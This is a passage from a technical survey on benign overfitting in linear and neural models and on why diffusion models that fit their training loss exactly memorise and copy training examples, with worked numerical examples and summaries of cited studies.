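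Suppose the strong part is a single coordinate equal to the true label, and a fraction q of the training labels is flipped. The weight that minimises the squared error is w = 1 − 2q. With 40 per cent of the labels flipped, w is 0.2, and every prediction still has the right sign. Halving w would raise the squared error but wouldn't change any classification.

Shamir proved that when a plane in the strong coordinates separates the classes with a margin, some positive rate of flipped labels is harmless for almost any distribution. With enough symmetry, any rate below one half is harmless. There are exceptions, including a constructed case where the minimiser classifies badly. These theorems apply when p grows much faster than n, so they don't conflict with the tempered overfitting that Mallinar and colleagues saw in image classifiers.

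Tsigler and colleagues studied a two-class problem in which both classes have covariance Σ and their centres are μ and −μ. They assumed many weak directions and a small rate of flipped labels. The error rate of a classifier with weight vector w depends on the ratio of μ·w to √(wᵀΣw). In regression, the model learns almost nothing in the weak directions, but in classification the error can be very small even when μ lies entirely in those directions. Every training input contains +μ or −μ, so multiplying each input by its label and summing gives n copies of μ, while the random parts largely cancel.

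Flipped labels drastically change the fitted weight vector, which becomes the noise-free solution times a random factor, plus a perpendicular component made of noise. When the classes are very far apart, the factor is almost as likely to be negative as positive, yet the accuracy guarantee still holds. The matching limit on how well the classifier can do applies only to unflipped labels, so the account of flipped labels is partly conjecture.

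*Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (2025) shows that overfitting stays benign when a linear classifier has an intercept, but that the intercept adds requirements on the dimension, which are strictest when labels are noisy. If all directions have equal variance, the existing conditions for benign overfitting already cover these requirements. Otherwise, the new requirements can be stricter.

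### Trained networks and transformers

Results are narrower for networks in which every layer is trained. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett proved in 2022 that a two-layer network can fit noisy labels and still classify nearly optimally. Their proof covers two well-separated classes and a smoothed activation function, and Mallinar and colleagues note that it needs the number of samples n to be at most of order d, the input dimension. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) lists later extensions to convolutional networks and transformers.

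In *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models*, Fisher, Li and colleagues (2025) studied random-feature networks, whose first layer stays frozen, trained on noisy function values and noisy gradients. They found settings where fitting both exactly is optimal. Their derivation is partly non-rigorous but agrees with simulations.

Transformers can also overfit to examples in their input. During in-context learning, a transformer uses labelled examples (the context) to label a new query without changing its weights. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) reports experiments with 40 per cent of the context labels flipped. The model reproduced the flipped labels and still classified clean queries perfectly, although training took longer in higher dimensions. When the query labels were noisy too, some configurations still overfitted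 benignly, but others did no better than chance. Higher dimension made this collapse more likely if the signal strength stayed the same, so extra dimensions help to hide noise only if the model can still detect the signal.

### Small changes to the input

The usual test error averages over new inputs, which barely vary in the weak directions, but an adversary can shift an input in any direction. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) considers the worst squared error under shifts of length at most δ. For a linear model, the most damaging shift points along the weights θ̂ or directly against them, and changes the prediction by δ‖θ̂‖. The excess error therefore grows by at least δ²‖θ̂‖².

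In the example with 100,000 weak directions and v = 1, the weak weights have a squared length of about 100 and the strong ones about 5, so ‖θ̂‖ is about 10. Shifting a typical input, which has length 3.9, by 0.4 can move the prediction by about 4, while the true function changes by 0.9 at most. This adds about 17 to the squared error, more than a thousand times the 0.015 that the fitted noise adds on ordinary inputs.

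Hao and Zhang proved that this is typical. If the conditions for benign overfitting hold and v is much larger than S_k/n (0.01 in the example), the ordinary excess error goes to zero as n grows while the adversarial error goes to infinity. The adversarial error grows because of the noise. Without noise, the shortest fit is a projection of the true weights, so it can't be longer than they are.

Adding a ridge penalty shortens the weights but also shrinks the signal. When the variances and the true weights both fall slowly, Hao and Zhang show that any penalty that keeps the adversarial error bounded makes the ordinary error many times larger than the interpolator's. They find the same vulnerability in two-layer networks in the kernel regime, assuming that d is much larger than n and the width is much larger than d².

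Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) reached a more hopeful result in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*. Linear classifiers trained on adversarially altered inputs can fit noisy labels and still come close to the best possible ordinary and adversarial error, provided the alterations are moderate. Hao and Zhang attribute the difference between the two findings to the lower noise level in Chen, Cao and Gu's work. Classification is also an easier task, since a shift does harm only if it changes the sign of the classifier's output.

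### What benign overfitting needs

For regression with the shortest exact fit, the conditions are:

- many more weak directions than training examples, with the variance spread widely enough among them that the weak parts of different inputs are nearly perpendicular;
- a signal concentrated in a few strong directions, and either linear in them or unrelated to the size of the weak parts;
- a test measure that ignores the weak directions, as the average squared error on new inputs very nearly does.

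## What does a diffusion model learn if it fits its training loss exactly?

A diffusion model that minimises its training loss exactly learns a function that reproduces the training examples when a sampler follows it down to zero noise. The loss is averaged over all possible noise, so it constrains the model at every point in space, and only one function minimises it. A regression loss, by contrast, constrains the model only at the n training inputs. Many functions fit the noisy labels at those inputs, and gradient descent can find one that also predicts well elsewhere, so fitting the noise can be harmless.

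### The empirical score

At a fixed noise level t, adding noise z to example x_i gives x_t = α_t x_i + σ_t z, so the regression target −z/σ_t equals (α_t x_i − x_t)/σ_t². The target is therefore the vector from the noised point x_t to the scaled training example α_t x_i, divided by the noise variance σ_t².

The model's input contains only the position x, though, and any of the n examples could have produced it. Under squared error, the best output is the average of the n possible arrows, each weighted by the probability that its example was the source:

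s(x, t) = w_1 (α_t x_1 − x)/σ_t² + … + w_n (α_t x_n − x)/σ_t²

w_i = exp(−‖x − α_t x_i‖²/(2σ_t²)) / (the sum of the same expression over all n examples)

*On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula for the empirical score by setting the derivative of the loss to zero at each x separately. The weights in this formula also give the best guess at the clean example, w_1 x_1 + … + w_n x_n, so a perfectly fitted model always guesses a weighted average of the training examples.

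Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) prove in *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models* that changing how the loss weights the noise levels does not change its minimiser, because the loss at each level can be minimised separately. The reweighting that Ho and colleagues introduced can therefore change which errors a real network makes, but not the function that a perfect fit would reach.

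### Two training points on a line

Suppose that the true distribution is a standard normal on a line, and that the training set happens to consist of the two points −1 and +1. A noised point has reached position 0.3 when σ_t = 0.1 and α_t is close to 1. The squared distance to +1 is 0.49 and to −1 is 1.69, so the exponents in the weights are −24.5 and −84.5. The point at +1 gets e^60 times as much weight as the point at −1, which leaves

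empirical score ≈ (1 − 0.3)/0.01 = 70

The population score at 0.3 is about −0.3, so it points weakly towards zero. The empirical score there has the opposite sign and is more than two hundred times as large in magnitude.

The two scores agree when the noise is high. The table uses the schedule in which α_t² + σ_t² = 1, so the population score is −0.3 at every noise level.

| σ_t² | α_t | Weight on the point +1 | Empirical score at 0.3 |
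|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.55 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.70 | −0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.997 | +6.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1.000 | +69.5 |

At σ_t² = 0.9, the empirical score is nearly right because the points −1 and +1 have the same mean (0) and variance (1) as the true distribution, and heavy noise blurs the finer differences. The harmful errors occur at low noise, in the last part of generation.

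### Following the score to zero noise

With this schedule, σ_t = 0.1 corresponds to t ≈ 0.005. The backward step moves a point by twice the score per unit of t, which is about 140 here. Over the remaining 0.005 units, the point moves 0.7, which is the distance to +1. Its speed doesn't fall on the way, because the distance and σ_t² shrink in proportion. Each step also adds noise, but the score is the distance to +1 divided by σ_t², which keeps shrinking, so the path still ends at +1. Under the population score, the same point would hardly drift and would end near 0.3, give or take 0.1, at a value that is not in the training set.

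The argument carries over to any number of examples and dimensions. Gu and colleagues look at the sampler's last step, from a tiny noise level to zero. Its output is a weighted average of the training examples, w_1 x_1 + … + w_n x_n. The ratio of two weights is w_i/w_j = exp((d_j² − d_i²)/(2σ_t²)), where d_i is the distance from the noisy input to x_i. As σ_t goes to zero, the weight on the nearest training example goes to 1, so the output becomes that example.

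Baptista and colleagues analyze the whole path of the deterministic version of the sampler, which adds no fresh noise. They divide space into one region per training example, containing the points closest to that example. They prove that a path can end only at a training example or on a border between regions, and that a path ending at a training example approaches it at a rate proportional to σ_t. For example, with training points at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), the two points pull equally on a path that starts on the vertical axis, so it ends on the border, at the origin. They conjecture that a path with a random start has zero probability of ending on a border, and their simulations are consistent with this.

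A diffusion model that fits its training loss exactly generates samples by drawing training examples at random. It generates an image that occurs k times in the training set k times as often as an image that occurs once.

### Why the lessons from regression do not carry over

An unrestricted diffusion model has only one exact fit, the empirical score. The noised training set has positive density everywhere, so departing from this score anywhere raises the loss. A preference for small weights therefore cannot lead to a different exact fit, and can help only by keeping the model away from the minimum. However, the density is tiny far from the training examples, so a network can get very close to the minimum while differing greatly from the empirical score there, which is why a model can overfit without copying its training examples.

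The noise also differs between regression and diffusion training. In regression, the error ε_i is the same every time training returns to example i, so the model can fit it. Diffusion training draws a new z at every step, so no particular draw recurs for the model to fit. Only the n examples stay fixed, and the model ends up fitting their positions. If training instead reused m fixed noise draws per example, the loss would constrain the model at only nm points, and a flexible model could again fit them exactly in many ways.

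The targets contain almost no noise in high dimension, because x_t nearly always identifies the example it came from. If the examples have 3,072 independent standard Gaussian coordinates and are noised to t = 0.1, any wrong example has around e^(−13,900) times the weight of the right one. Real images have strongly correlated pixels, so their weights are less extreme.

The usual reason for not fitting a regression model too closely is that the labels contain errors. In diffusion training, each target is correct, because it points to x_i, the example that x_t came from. The exact fit is wrong only for new data, because a new noised image comes from an example outside the training set, while the empirical score still points to one inside it. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues conclude that the classical reason for early stopping, avoiding the noise in the labels, doesn't apply. Early stopping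 can still help, because a model that fits the training loss exactly learns the wrong score for new data.

### Copies from trained networks

All this assumes a perfect fit, which a real network may never reach. In 2022 and 2023, studies began to show that real networks sometimes come close enough to copy. Sharma and Martiniani (2026) summarise these studies in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*. Somepalli and colleagues compared generated images with training images and found that Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, sometimes replicated its training data. Their follow-up study found that duplicates in the training set only partly explained the copying. Text prompts mattered about as much, and models without prompts copied much less.

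Carlini and colleagues then tried to extract training images on a large scale. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training examples and had Stable Diffusion generate 500 images for each, 175 million in all. If at least ten of the 500 images for a caption were nearly identical, they compared those images with the training set. They confirmed 94 extracted images under a strict distance criterion and 109 by eye. The 94 images amount to about one caption in 3,700, from a list chosen to favour copying.

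They also trained 16 models without prompts, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and recovered 1,280 distinct training images from about a million samples. So copying is rare in these models, but it happens even at ordinary training-set sizes.

Gu and colleagues measured how copying depends on the size of the training set. They trained EDM, then a leading image diffusion model, on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation and generated 10,000 images from each trained model. They counted an image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. This criterion matches human judgement well, although it would miss a copy of an image that occurs twice in the training set.

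With all 50,000 training images, none of the samples were copies at any point in training. With 5,000 or 2,000 images, copies appeared within the standard 4,000 passes through the data. After ten times as much training, copies made up more than 90 per cent of the samples from a model trained on 1,000 images, but no more than half of those from a model trained on 5,000.

To compare settings, Gu and colleagues estimated the largest training set at which about 90 per cent of the samples are still copies. For their baseline network it was about 1,000 images. Other settings moved it considerably:

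- Shrinking the images from 32 by 32 pixels to 16 by 16 raised it to just over 4,000, and shrinking them to 8 by 8 raised it to about 8,000.
- Making the network two and a half times as wide raised it to about 5,000. Making it deeper helped only up to a point, after which copying declined.
- Strong weight decay nearly eliminated copying. At 2,000 images, raising the penalty from zero to 0.05 cut the share of copies from 61 per cent to 0.03 per cent.

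Gu and colleagues gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images its own meaningless label and trained the network to generate images given the label. More than 65 per cent of the samples were copies of training images, compared with none for the same model without labels. The formula suggests this is because the minimiser averages only over the examples that share the given label. With one example per label, the score is (α_t x_i − x)/σ_t², which points straight towards a single image. The network then only has to look up an image by its label, which is much easier than representing an average over all 50,000.

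Without this help, fitting the diffusion loss is much harder than fitting labels. Gu and colleagues point out that the Inception network that fitted most of the ImageNet labels had under 25 million parameters, while EDM, with about 56 million, does not copy even 50,000 small images. A classifier has to produce one answer at each training input, while a diffusion model has to match a function over the noised points around each example, at every noise level.

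Fine-tuning on a small dataset can make copying common again in large models. When Gu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Stable Diffusion's denoising network on 400 images from ten ImageNet classes, with the class name in each prompt, 47 per cent of the model's samples were copies. With 2,000 images, the share was 0.2 per cent.

### Measurements from 2026

Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, trained a small diffusion model of 3.9 million parameters on subsets of CIFAR-10 and drew 500 samples from each trained model. They counted a sample as a copy if it lay within a quarter of the typical spacing between real images. With 100 training images, 483 of the 500 samples were copies. The number fell to 401 with 200 images, 103 with 500 images, 2 and 6 in two runs with 1,000 images, and zero with 2,000 or more. Tripling the training time at 1,000 images raised the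 count to 24. Copying dropped off at a smaller training set size than in the experiments of Gu and colleagues, who used a baseline network of roughly 35 million parameters and a different definition of a copy.

The main concern with common tests for copying is that they have no sound baseline. An image can lie close to a training image just because real images are common in that region. One remedy is to pool the training images with held-out images, shuffle the labels "training" and "held-out" many times, and check whether generated samples lie closer to the true training images than to those labelled "training" by the shuffles. A standard older test gave a positive result for dependence on the training set in 10 of 24 generators that copied essentially nothing. On a benchmark of prompts known to trigger copying in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a stricter audit confirmed copying in 36 of 61 images,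 while limiting the expected share of false alarms among confirmed images to 5 per cent. Because the prompts were selected for copying, this result does not estimate how often the model copies in ordinary use.

Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained six models on between 128 and 4,096 ImageNet images at 64 by 64 pixels. After about a million training steps, all the samples were copies for every training set except the largest. The loss on held-out images kept falling throughout, so a model can be copying even while its held-out loss falls. This fits poorly with the simplest reading of the theory, in which an exact fit would do badly on held-out images, but the paper covers only two datasets.

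*You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) reports that large text-to-image models produce far fewer verbatim copies of training images than early ones did when their developers removed duplicates from the training data. Template copies, which repeat only part of a training image, remain a separate problem. For example, Sharma and Martiniani show that Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces a furnished room from online shop listings with the same layout but different pictures on the wall. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) describes near-duplicates as rare and hard to elicit from modern models, and only about 25 of the 1,200 image pairs in its evaluation set are near-duplicates.

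## Why can a diffusion model not set the noise aside?

A regression model can fit noise using directions that barely affect its predictions. The easiest way to check whether a score model can do the same is to study a linear one, because its exact fit has a formula. A linear model is too simple to represent the empirical score, so it can't copy training examples. Its exact fit still has large errors on new data, so overfitting can harm a diffusion model even without copying.

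### A score model with an exact solution

Farghly and colleagues analyse a linear random-feature network, s(x) = AWx. The first layer W turns the d coordinates of x into p random features, and training adjusts only A. They fix the noise level t and average the loss over all possible noise. The network depends on A and W only through their product H = AW, a d × d matrix.

Suppose the data average zero and have covariance Σ. The training set has the empirical covariance Σ̂, which is the average of x_i x_iᵀ over the n examples. After noising, the two covariances are

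Σ_t = α_t²Σ + σ_t²I for new data

Σ̂_t = α_t²Σ̂ + σ_t²I for the training set

Finding the exact fit takes three steps.

1. The loss is the average of ‖Hx_t + z/σ_t‖² over the training examples and the noise. Expanding the square gives tr(HΣ̂_tHᵀ) + 2 tr(H) + d/σ_t², because x_t zᵀ averages σ_t I.
2. If p is at least d, H can be any d × d matrix. Setting the derivative to zero gives HΣ̂_t = −I.
3. The term σ_t²I makes every eigenvalue of Σ̂_t positive, so Σ̂_t has an inverse and there is exactly one solution, H = −Σ̂_t⁻¹.

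The true score of Gaussian data is −Σ_t⁻¹x. The fitted model is therefore the score of a Gaussian that has the covariance of the training set instead of the true one. For such data, a lemma of Farghly and colleagues gives the training loss and the error on new data:

σ_t² × training loss = d − σ_t² tr(Σ̂_t⁻¹)

score error = ‖(Σ̂_t⁻¹ − Σ_t⁻¹)Σ_t^(1/2)‖², the sum of the squared entries of the matrix

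Neither expression contains the width p once p reaches d. Extra features beyond that point don't change the fitted function in this model, whereas in regression they can give the shortest fit more weak directions over which to spread the noise.

### Directions in which the training set does not vary

Farghly and colleagues compare the score model with a regression that uses the same inputs and network, where each x_i has the noiseless label Bx_i for some fixed matrix B. Zero training error then requires (H − B)Σ̂ = 0. When n is below d, Σ̂ has a null space, and this condition doesn't constrain H there. With 1,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, H has more than six million free parameters. The exact fit with the smallest norm sets H to zero on the null space, so its only error comes from missing the part of B that acts there. That error is harmless if B is small on the null space or if new inputs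 hardly vary there.

The score model can't set the noise aside, because the added noise points in every direction, including those in which the training examples don't vary. In any such unseen direction, a noised training input is just σ_t z. Its target is −z/σ_t, which equals −x_t/σ_t², so the best slope there is exactly −1/σ_t².

New data do vary in that direction. If their variance there is λ, the noised coordinate has variance α_t²λ + σ_t², and the correct slope is −1/(α_t²λ + σ_t²). The fitted slope is too steep, as if the whole coordinate were added noise. Equivalently, the fitted model always predicts zero for the clean coordinate.

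So a linear diffusion model does ignore some directions, but they are the wrong ones, because its samples then don't vary in them. A regression model that ignores a direction loses only what that direction contributed to the label, which may be nothing.

The formula for Σ̂_t also contains a counterpart to the self-induced penalty in regression. Dividing it by α_t² gives Σ̂ plus σ_t²/α_t² times the identity, the same form as in ridge regression. Unlike the lasting penalty that the weak directions supplied in the regression examples, this one comes only from the noise the engineer added, and it shrinks towards zero as generation approaches clean data.

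### The size of the error

In an unseen direction of variance λ, the average squared difference between the two scores is

α_t⁴λ² / (σ_t⁴ (α_t²λ + σ_t²))

When σ_t² is much smaller than λ, this is about λ/σ_t⁴. Halving the noise variance then roughly quadruples the error.

Farghly and colleagues turn this into a limit for Gaussian data with the same variance β in every direction. They let n, d and p grow together with fixed ratios, where d and p both exceed n. The score error per dimension approaches

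(min(p, d) − n)/d × α_t⁴β² / (σ_t⁴ (α_t²β + σ_t²)) + max(0, 1 − p/d) × 1/(α_t²β + σ_t²)

plus a remainder of order n/d. For a network with p at least d, the formula counts d − n unseen directions and charges each of them the error above. A narrower network can respond to only p directions. It makes the same error in p − n of those and outputs zero in the d − p directions that it can't represent.

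The figures below come from the exact limits, including the remainder, for β = 1, the schedule in which α_t² + σ_t² = 1, ten dimensions per example and a network with p at least d. A model that always outputs zero would score 1 in each of the last four columns.

| t | σ_t² | Score error per dimension | Noise-prediction error, training examples | Noise-prediction error, new examples | Best possible on new examples |
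|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 18 | 0.10 | 4.2 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 2,200 | 0.10 | 45 | 0.98 |

At t = 1 the fitted model is nearly as good as possible. At t = 0.1 its error on new examples is about four times that of a model that ignores its input, and at t = 0.01 it is 45 times as large. Its training error stays around 0.1 at all three noise levels. At the two lower levels, that is far below the error any model could achieve on new data, which is a sign of overfitting.

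The experiment depends on fitting the model separately at each noise level, as in the theory. Real networks use the same weights for all levels, which changes the outcome.

### The score is largest where the data vary least

Even if a preference for small weights might force the score model to output zero in the unseen directions, the model would still have a large error there. In regression, the benign cases had nearly all the signal in a few strong directions. The score's slope, by contrast, is largest in the weakest directions, since its size in a direction of variance λ is 1/(α_t²λ + σ_t²). Ignoring that direction adds the slope squared times the variance of x_t to the expected squared error, and this product also equals 1/(α_t²λ + σ_t²).

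In the regression example, 5 strong directions have variance 1 and 100,000 weak ones have variance 0.0001. At σ_t² = 0.0001, ignoring a strong direction adds about 1 to the score's average squared error, and ignoring a weak one adds 5,000. All five strong directions together account for about one part in a hundred million of the score's average squared length.

Farghly and colleagues describe this as a missing alignment. A regression target can happen to line up with the strong directions of the data because the label may depend on anything, but the covariance of Gaussian data determines its score, so the score lacks that freedom. A shortest-fit rule would therefore leave out most of what the model is supposed to learn.

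*Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* gives a different explanation, in which training's preference for well-behaved solutions still operates fully in diffusion models. With m fixed noise draws per example, many solutions fit exactly, and training picks one that also does well on fresh noise. But that noise is still added to the same n examples, so the solution is close to the empirical score. The two explanations are compatible. This one describes where training pushes the model, and the other shows why a model that ends up there does so badly on new data.

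### The regression example as a generation problem

A large score error doesn't determine how bad the samples are. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues note that standard results on sampling show that small score errors lead to small errors in the generated distribution. When the score errors are large, one has to examine the generated distribution itself.

*Generalization Dynamics of Linear Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2025) shows that samples from a linear diffusion model follow a Gaussian with covariance Σ̂ plus a small constant times the identity. The constant comes from regularisation or from the finite number of sampling steps. If an ideal sampler stops at noise level t, the samples have covariance Σ̂_t, while the noised true data have covariance Σ_t.

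The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the gap between two such distributions. Here it is the average, over new examples, of the logarithm of the true density divided by the model's density. It is zero only if the distributions are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For two Gaussians with mean zero in one dimension, where the true variance is r times the model's, it equals

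½ (r − 1 − ln r)

None of the papers applies this to the regression example, but the calculation is short. The data have 100,005 dimensions and the training set has 1,000 examples, which leaves 99,005 unseen directions. The true variance is 0.0001 in nearly all of them. At σ_t² = 0.0001, the noised data have variance 0.0002 in these directions and the model's samples have variance 0.0001, so r is 2 and each of these directions contributes 0.15 nats. The next table gives the results at other noise levels.

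| σ_t² | Variance of noised data | Variance of model's samples | Cost per direction (nats) | Cost of 99,005 directions (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.01 | 0.00002 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.0011 | 0.001 | 0.0023 | 230 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.15 | 15,200 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00011 | 0.00001 | 3.8 | 376,000 |

Ignoring the same directions added almost no error in regression, but in the diffusion model it adds about 15,200 nats at σ_t² = 0.0001. Other errors bring the total to roughly 17,000 nats, mostly because the model overstates the variance in the 1,000 directions that the training examples do span.

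The harm begins once the variance of the added noise is no larger than that of the data in the unseen directions, because larger noise hides the difference. Stopping generation early, at σ_t² = 0.01, would avoid nearly all of the harm shown in the table, but the samples would carry noise with a hundred times the variance of the data in each weak direction. Farghly and colleagues report that popular implementations stop at t between 0.00001 and 0.001, which corresponds to σ_t² between about 0.00002 and 0.002.

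Rescaling a direction in the data doesn't change the KL divergence, so a missing variation counts the same whether it is a change in the background colour or a texture too faint to see. This is the right standard for a model that has to reproduce the whole distribution, though someone who only looks at the pictures might be satisfied with a less strict one.

### How many examples a linear model needs

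Merger and Goldt reached the null-space explanation independently of Farghly and colleagues. Their formula for the gap between test loss and training loss sums (true variance − empirical variance) / (α_t² × empirical variance + σ_t²)² over the eigenvectors of Σ̂. The denominator is smallest for unseen directions at low noise, so these directions dominate the gap whenever n is below d. They measure the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the learned distribution to the true one, which in the example would give 0.097 nats per unseen direction at σ_t² = 0.0001 instead of 0.15.

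Merger and Goldt also study data whose variances fall off steeply, as in photographs, where broad features such as background colour account for most of the variance and fine details for little. They find that a steeper fall reduces the damage, because a missing direction matters less if the data hardly vary in it. The table shows the same effect, since missing a direction does little harm if its variance is well below the noise level at which generation stops.

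However, the two regimes met at n = d regardless of steepness. Below n = d, the gap between training and test loss is large. Above it, the test loss levels off and the KL divergence per dimension is about d/(4n), whatever the covariance. Merger and Goldt also trained U-Nets, the usual nonlinear networks for image diffusion, on photographs. Their test loss levelled off around n = d too, although they beat the linear models when data were plentiful. *A solvable generative model with a linear, one-step denoiser (2024)* likewise finds that the KL divergence per dimension depends only on d/n.

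A linear score model needs many examples per dimension, whereas the regression example needed many for each of only five strong directions. With 3,072 dimensions and 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10, d/(4n) is 0.015 nats per dimension, or about 47 nats in total, if the data are Gaussian. Merger and Goldt conclude that diffusion models emphasize every direction in which the data vary, not only those in which they vary most.

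### Does the harm depend on predicting noise?

A network can predict the clean example instead of the noise. The two predictions are equivalent because each determines the other given x_t. But Merger and Goldt find that they give very different impressions of overfitting.

In the example at σ_t² = 0.0001, the fitted model's excess error in each unseen direction is 0.5 when it predicts the noise, where always guessing zero would give a total error of 1. When the same fitted model predicts the clean data, the excess is 0.00005, which looks negligible next to the variance of 1 in each strong direction. Merger and Goldt's simulations show the same pattern. When the variances fall steeply, the data-prediction test loss hardly changes with the size of the training set, while the noise-prediction loss and the KL divergence clearly do.

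The test loss emphasizes weak directions because the model predicts noise, but errors in those directions affect the samples just as much when the model predicts the data. Linear models trained to convergence on either target have the same KL divergence, and they learn each direction at the same speed. Predicting the data therefore makes the error harder to see in the test loss without improving the generated distribution.

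A low data-prediction error is therefore also weak evidence of benign overfitting. Like the usual test error in regression, it gives little weight to weak directions, which are where the model goes wrong.

### Classifying images with one informative patch

The linear model shows what an exact fit looks like, but not what gradient descent learns when it trains every layer of a nonlinear network. A small model of image data makes it possible to compare a classifier with a denoiser in that setting.

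Each input has two patches of d numbers. One is the signal, a fixed vector μ multiplied by the label, +1 or −1. The other is Gaussian noise, drawn afresh for each example and independent of the label, like the background in a photograph of a cat. The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, is the length of μ divided by the typical length of the noise patch. In high dimension the noise patches of different examples are nearly perpendicular, so a sufficiently flexible network can use them to memorise the training labels.

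Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a two-layer classifier by gradient descent on such data. Each neuron applies its weights to both patches and raises the positive part of the result to a power above 2. With the third power, the outcome depends on n·SNR³:

- If it is large, some neurons learn the signal, no neuron memorises the noise patches, and both the training loss and the test loss become very small.
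- If it is small, neurons memorise the noise patches and barely learn the signal. The training loss becomes just as small, but the test loss stays above a constant.

All the labels in this model are correct, so the noise is only irrelevant variation in the input. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, added a small fraction of flipped labels and used the standard ReLU activation, max(0, a). When n·d·SNR⁴ is above a threshold, their network fits the flipped labels and its test error comes close to the flip rate, which is the best possible. Below the threshold, the test error exceeds the flip rate by at least 0.1. In a simulation with 20 training examples, 100 dimensions per patch, a signal of length 5 and 10 per cent of the labels flipped, the training loss went to zero while the test error reached the optimal 0.1.

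In the proof of Kou and colleagues, the network memorises the noise patches even when it generalises nearly perfectly. The stored patches are harmless because, like the spikes in regression, they barely affect the network's output on a new image.

### A denoiser learns both patches

Han, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models*, trained a classifier and a denoiser on the same two-patch data, in which each class has its own signal vector μ. The neurons in both networks square their responses, and the denoiser uses each neuron's weights twice, once to process the input and once to produce the output. They measured what a neuron with weights w had learned by comparing its response to the signal, |w·μ|, with its response to the noise patch ξ_i of a training example, |w·ξ_i|.

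For the classifier, they proved that if n·SNR² is above some constant, training reaches a low loss with a strong response to the signal and almost none to the noise. If n·SNR² is below a second, smaller constant, training reaches a low loss with a strong response to the noise and almost none to the signal. For the denoiser, they proved that gradient descent reaches a point where the gradient is zero and where, for every neuron, |w·μ| divided by |w·ξ_i| is n·SNR² up to constant factors. When n·SNR² is near 1, the denoiser therefore learns both patches about equally, while a moderate change in n·SNR² switches the classifier from learning mostly one patch to learning mostly the other.

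The difference comes from how the responses grow early in training. A classifier neuron squares its response, so the gradient is proportional to the current response, which therefore grows exponentially. All the examples of a class contribute to the growth of its signal response, while only one example contributes to the growth of each noise response, which is why n appears in the threshold. If the signal response grows at twice the rate of the noise response, it will have grown ten thousandfold by the time the noise response has grown a hundredfold. In the denoiser, the early gradient on a neuron depends on the length of its weights and hardly at all on its current response. Both responses therefore grow in proportion to training time, and a signal response that grows twice as fast increases by only twice as much.

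Han and colleagues tested this with 30 examples, 1,000 dimensions per patch and 20 neurons. They trained the denoiser at t = 0.2, with 2,000 noise draws per example at every step.

| Signal length | n·SNR² | Classifier, training accuracy | Classifier, test accuracy | Classifier learns mainly | Denoiser learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 100% | about 50% | noise | both |
| 15 | 6.75 | 100% | 100% | signal | both |

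At n·SNR² = 3 the classifier also learned the two patches about equally. At 1.92 and 4.32 it leaned towards one of them.

They repeated the comparison on handwritten digits by attaching a patch of Gaussian noise to each MNIST image. When trained on 50 zeros and 50 ones with the digits dimmed to a tenth of their brightness, the classifier relied on the noise patch and did no better than chance on new images. With the digits at half brightness, it was nearly always right. The denoiser learned both the digit and the noise patch at either brightness, and it did so again at a higher noise level (t = 0.8) and with all ten digits. The measured responses are the clearest evidence of this. The reconstructed images are weaker evidence that it learned the noise patch, because a denoiser that removed too little noise would also leave something that looks like noise there.

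### What the two-patch results support

Merger and Goldt found in linear models that a supervised model may ignore the noise, while a diffusion model represents both signal and noise. They cite the work of Han and colleagues as a sign of the same effect, but the comparison needs some care.

Some classifiers learn both patches too. In the ReLU classifier of Kou and colleagues, the response to the signal divided by the average response to the training noise patches is also n·SNR², up to constants. The all-or-nothing behaviour of the other classifiers comes partly from activations that square or cube the response. So the tasks differ more sharply in how learning the noise affects performance on new images. A classifier can memorize training backgrounds and still label new images correctly, because it never has to produce a background. The denoiser's loss, however, covers every pixel of both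 patches.

A model can also represent the training noise without representing the distribution it came from. Han and colleagues measure how strongly the neurons respond to the noise patches in the training set, whereas a good generator would produce new backgrounds with the right variance in every direction. In high dimension, a new background is nearly perpendicular to all the training ones, so a strong response to the training backgrounds helps little in producing new ones. Han and colleagues present the balance between signal and noise as an advantage, and it may well be one for learning features that are useful in other tasks. For generation, a strong response to individual training backgrounds looks more like the overfitting in the linear model.

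The theorem also holds only under demanding conditions. It requires d to be at least of order n⁷ times the fifth power of the number of neurons. For 30 examples and 20 neurons, that is about 7 × 10¹⁶ before constants. The experiment used 1,000 dimensions, so the simulations support the result far outside the range the proof covers. The theorem also assumes a denoiser with separate weights for each noise level and a fixed, small number of neurons. The proof shows that a point with zero gradient lies on the training path, but not that this point minimises the loss. It assumes that α_t and σ_t are both of moderate size, which excludes the low noise levels where the linear model's error becomes very large.

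## Does the failure hold for every network, and how much data would remove it?

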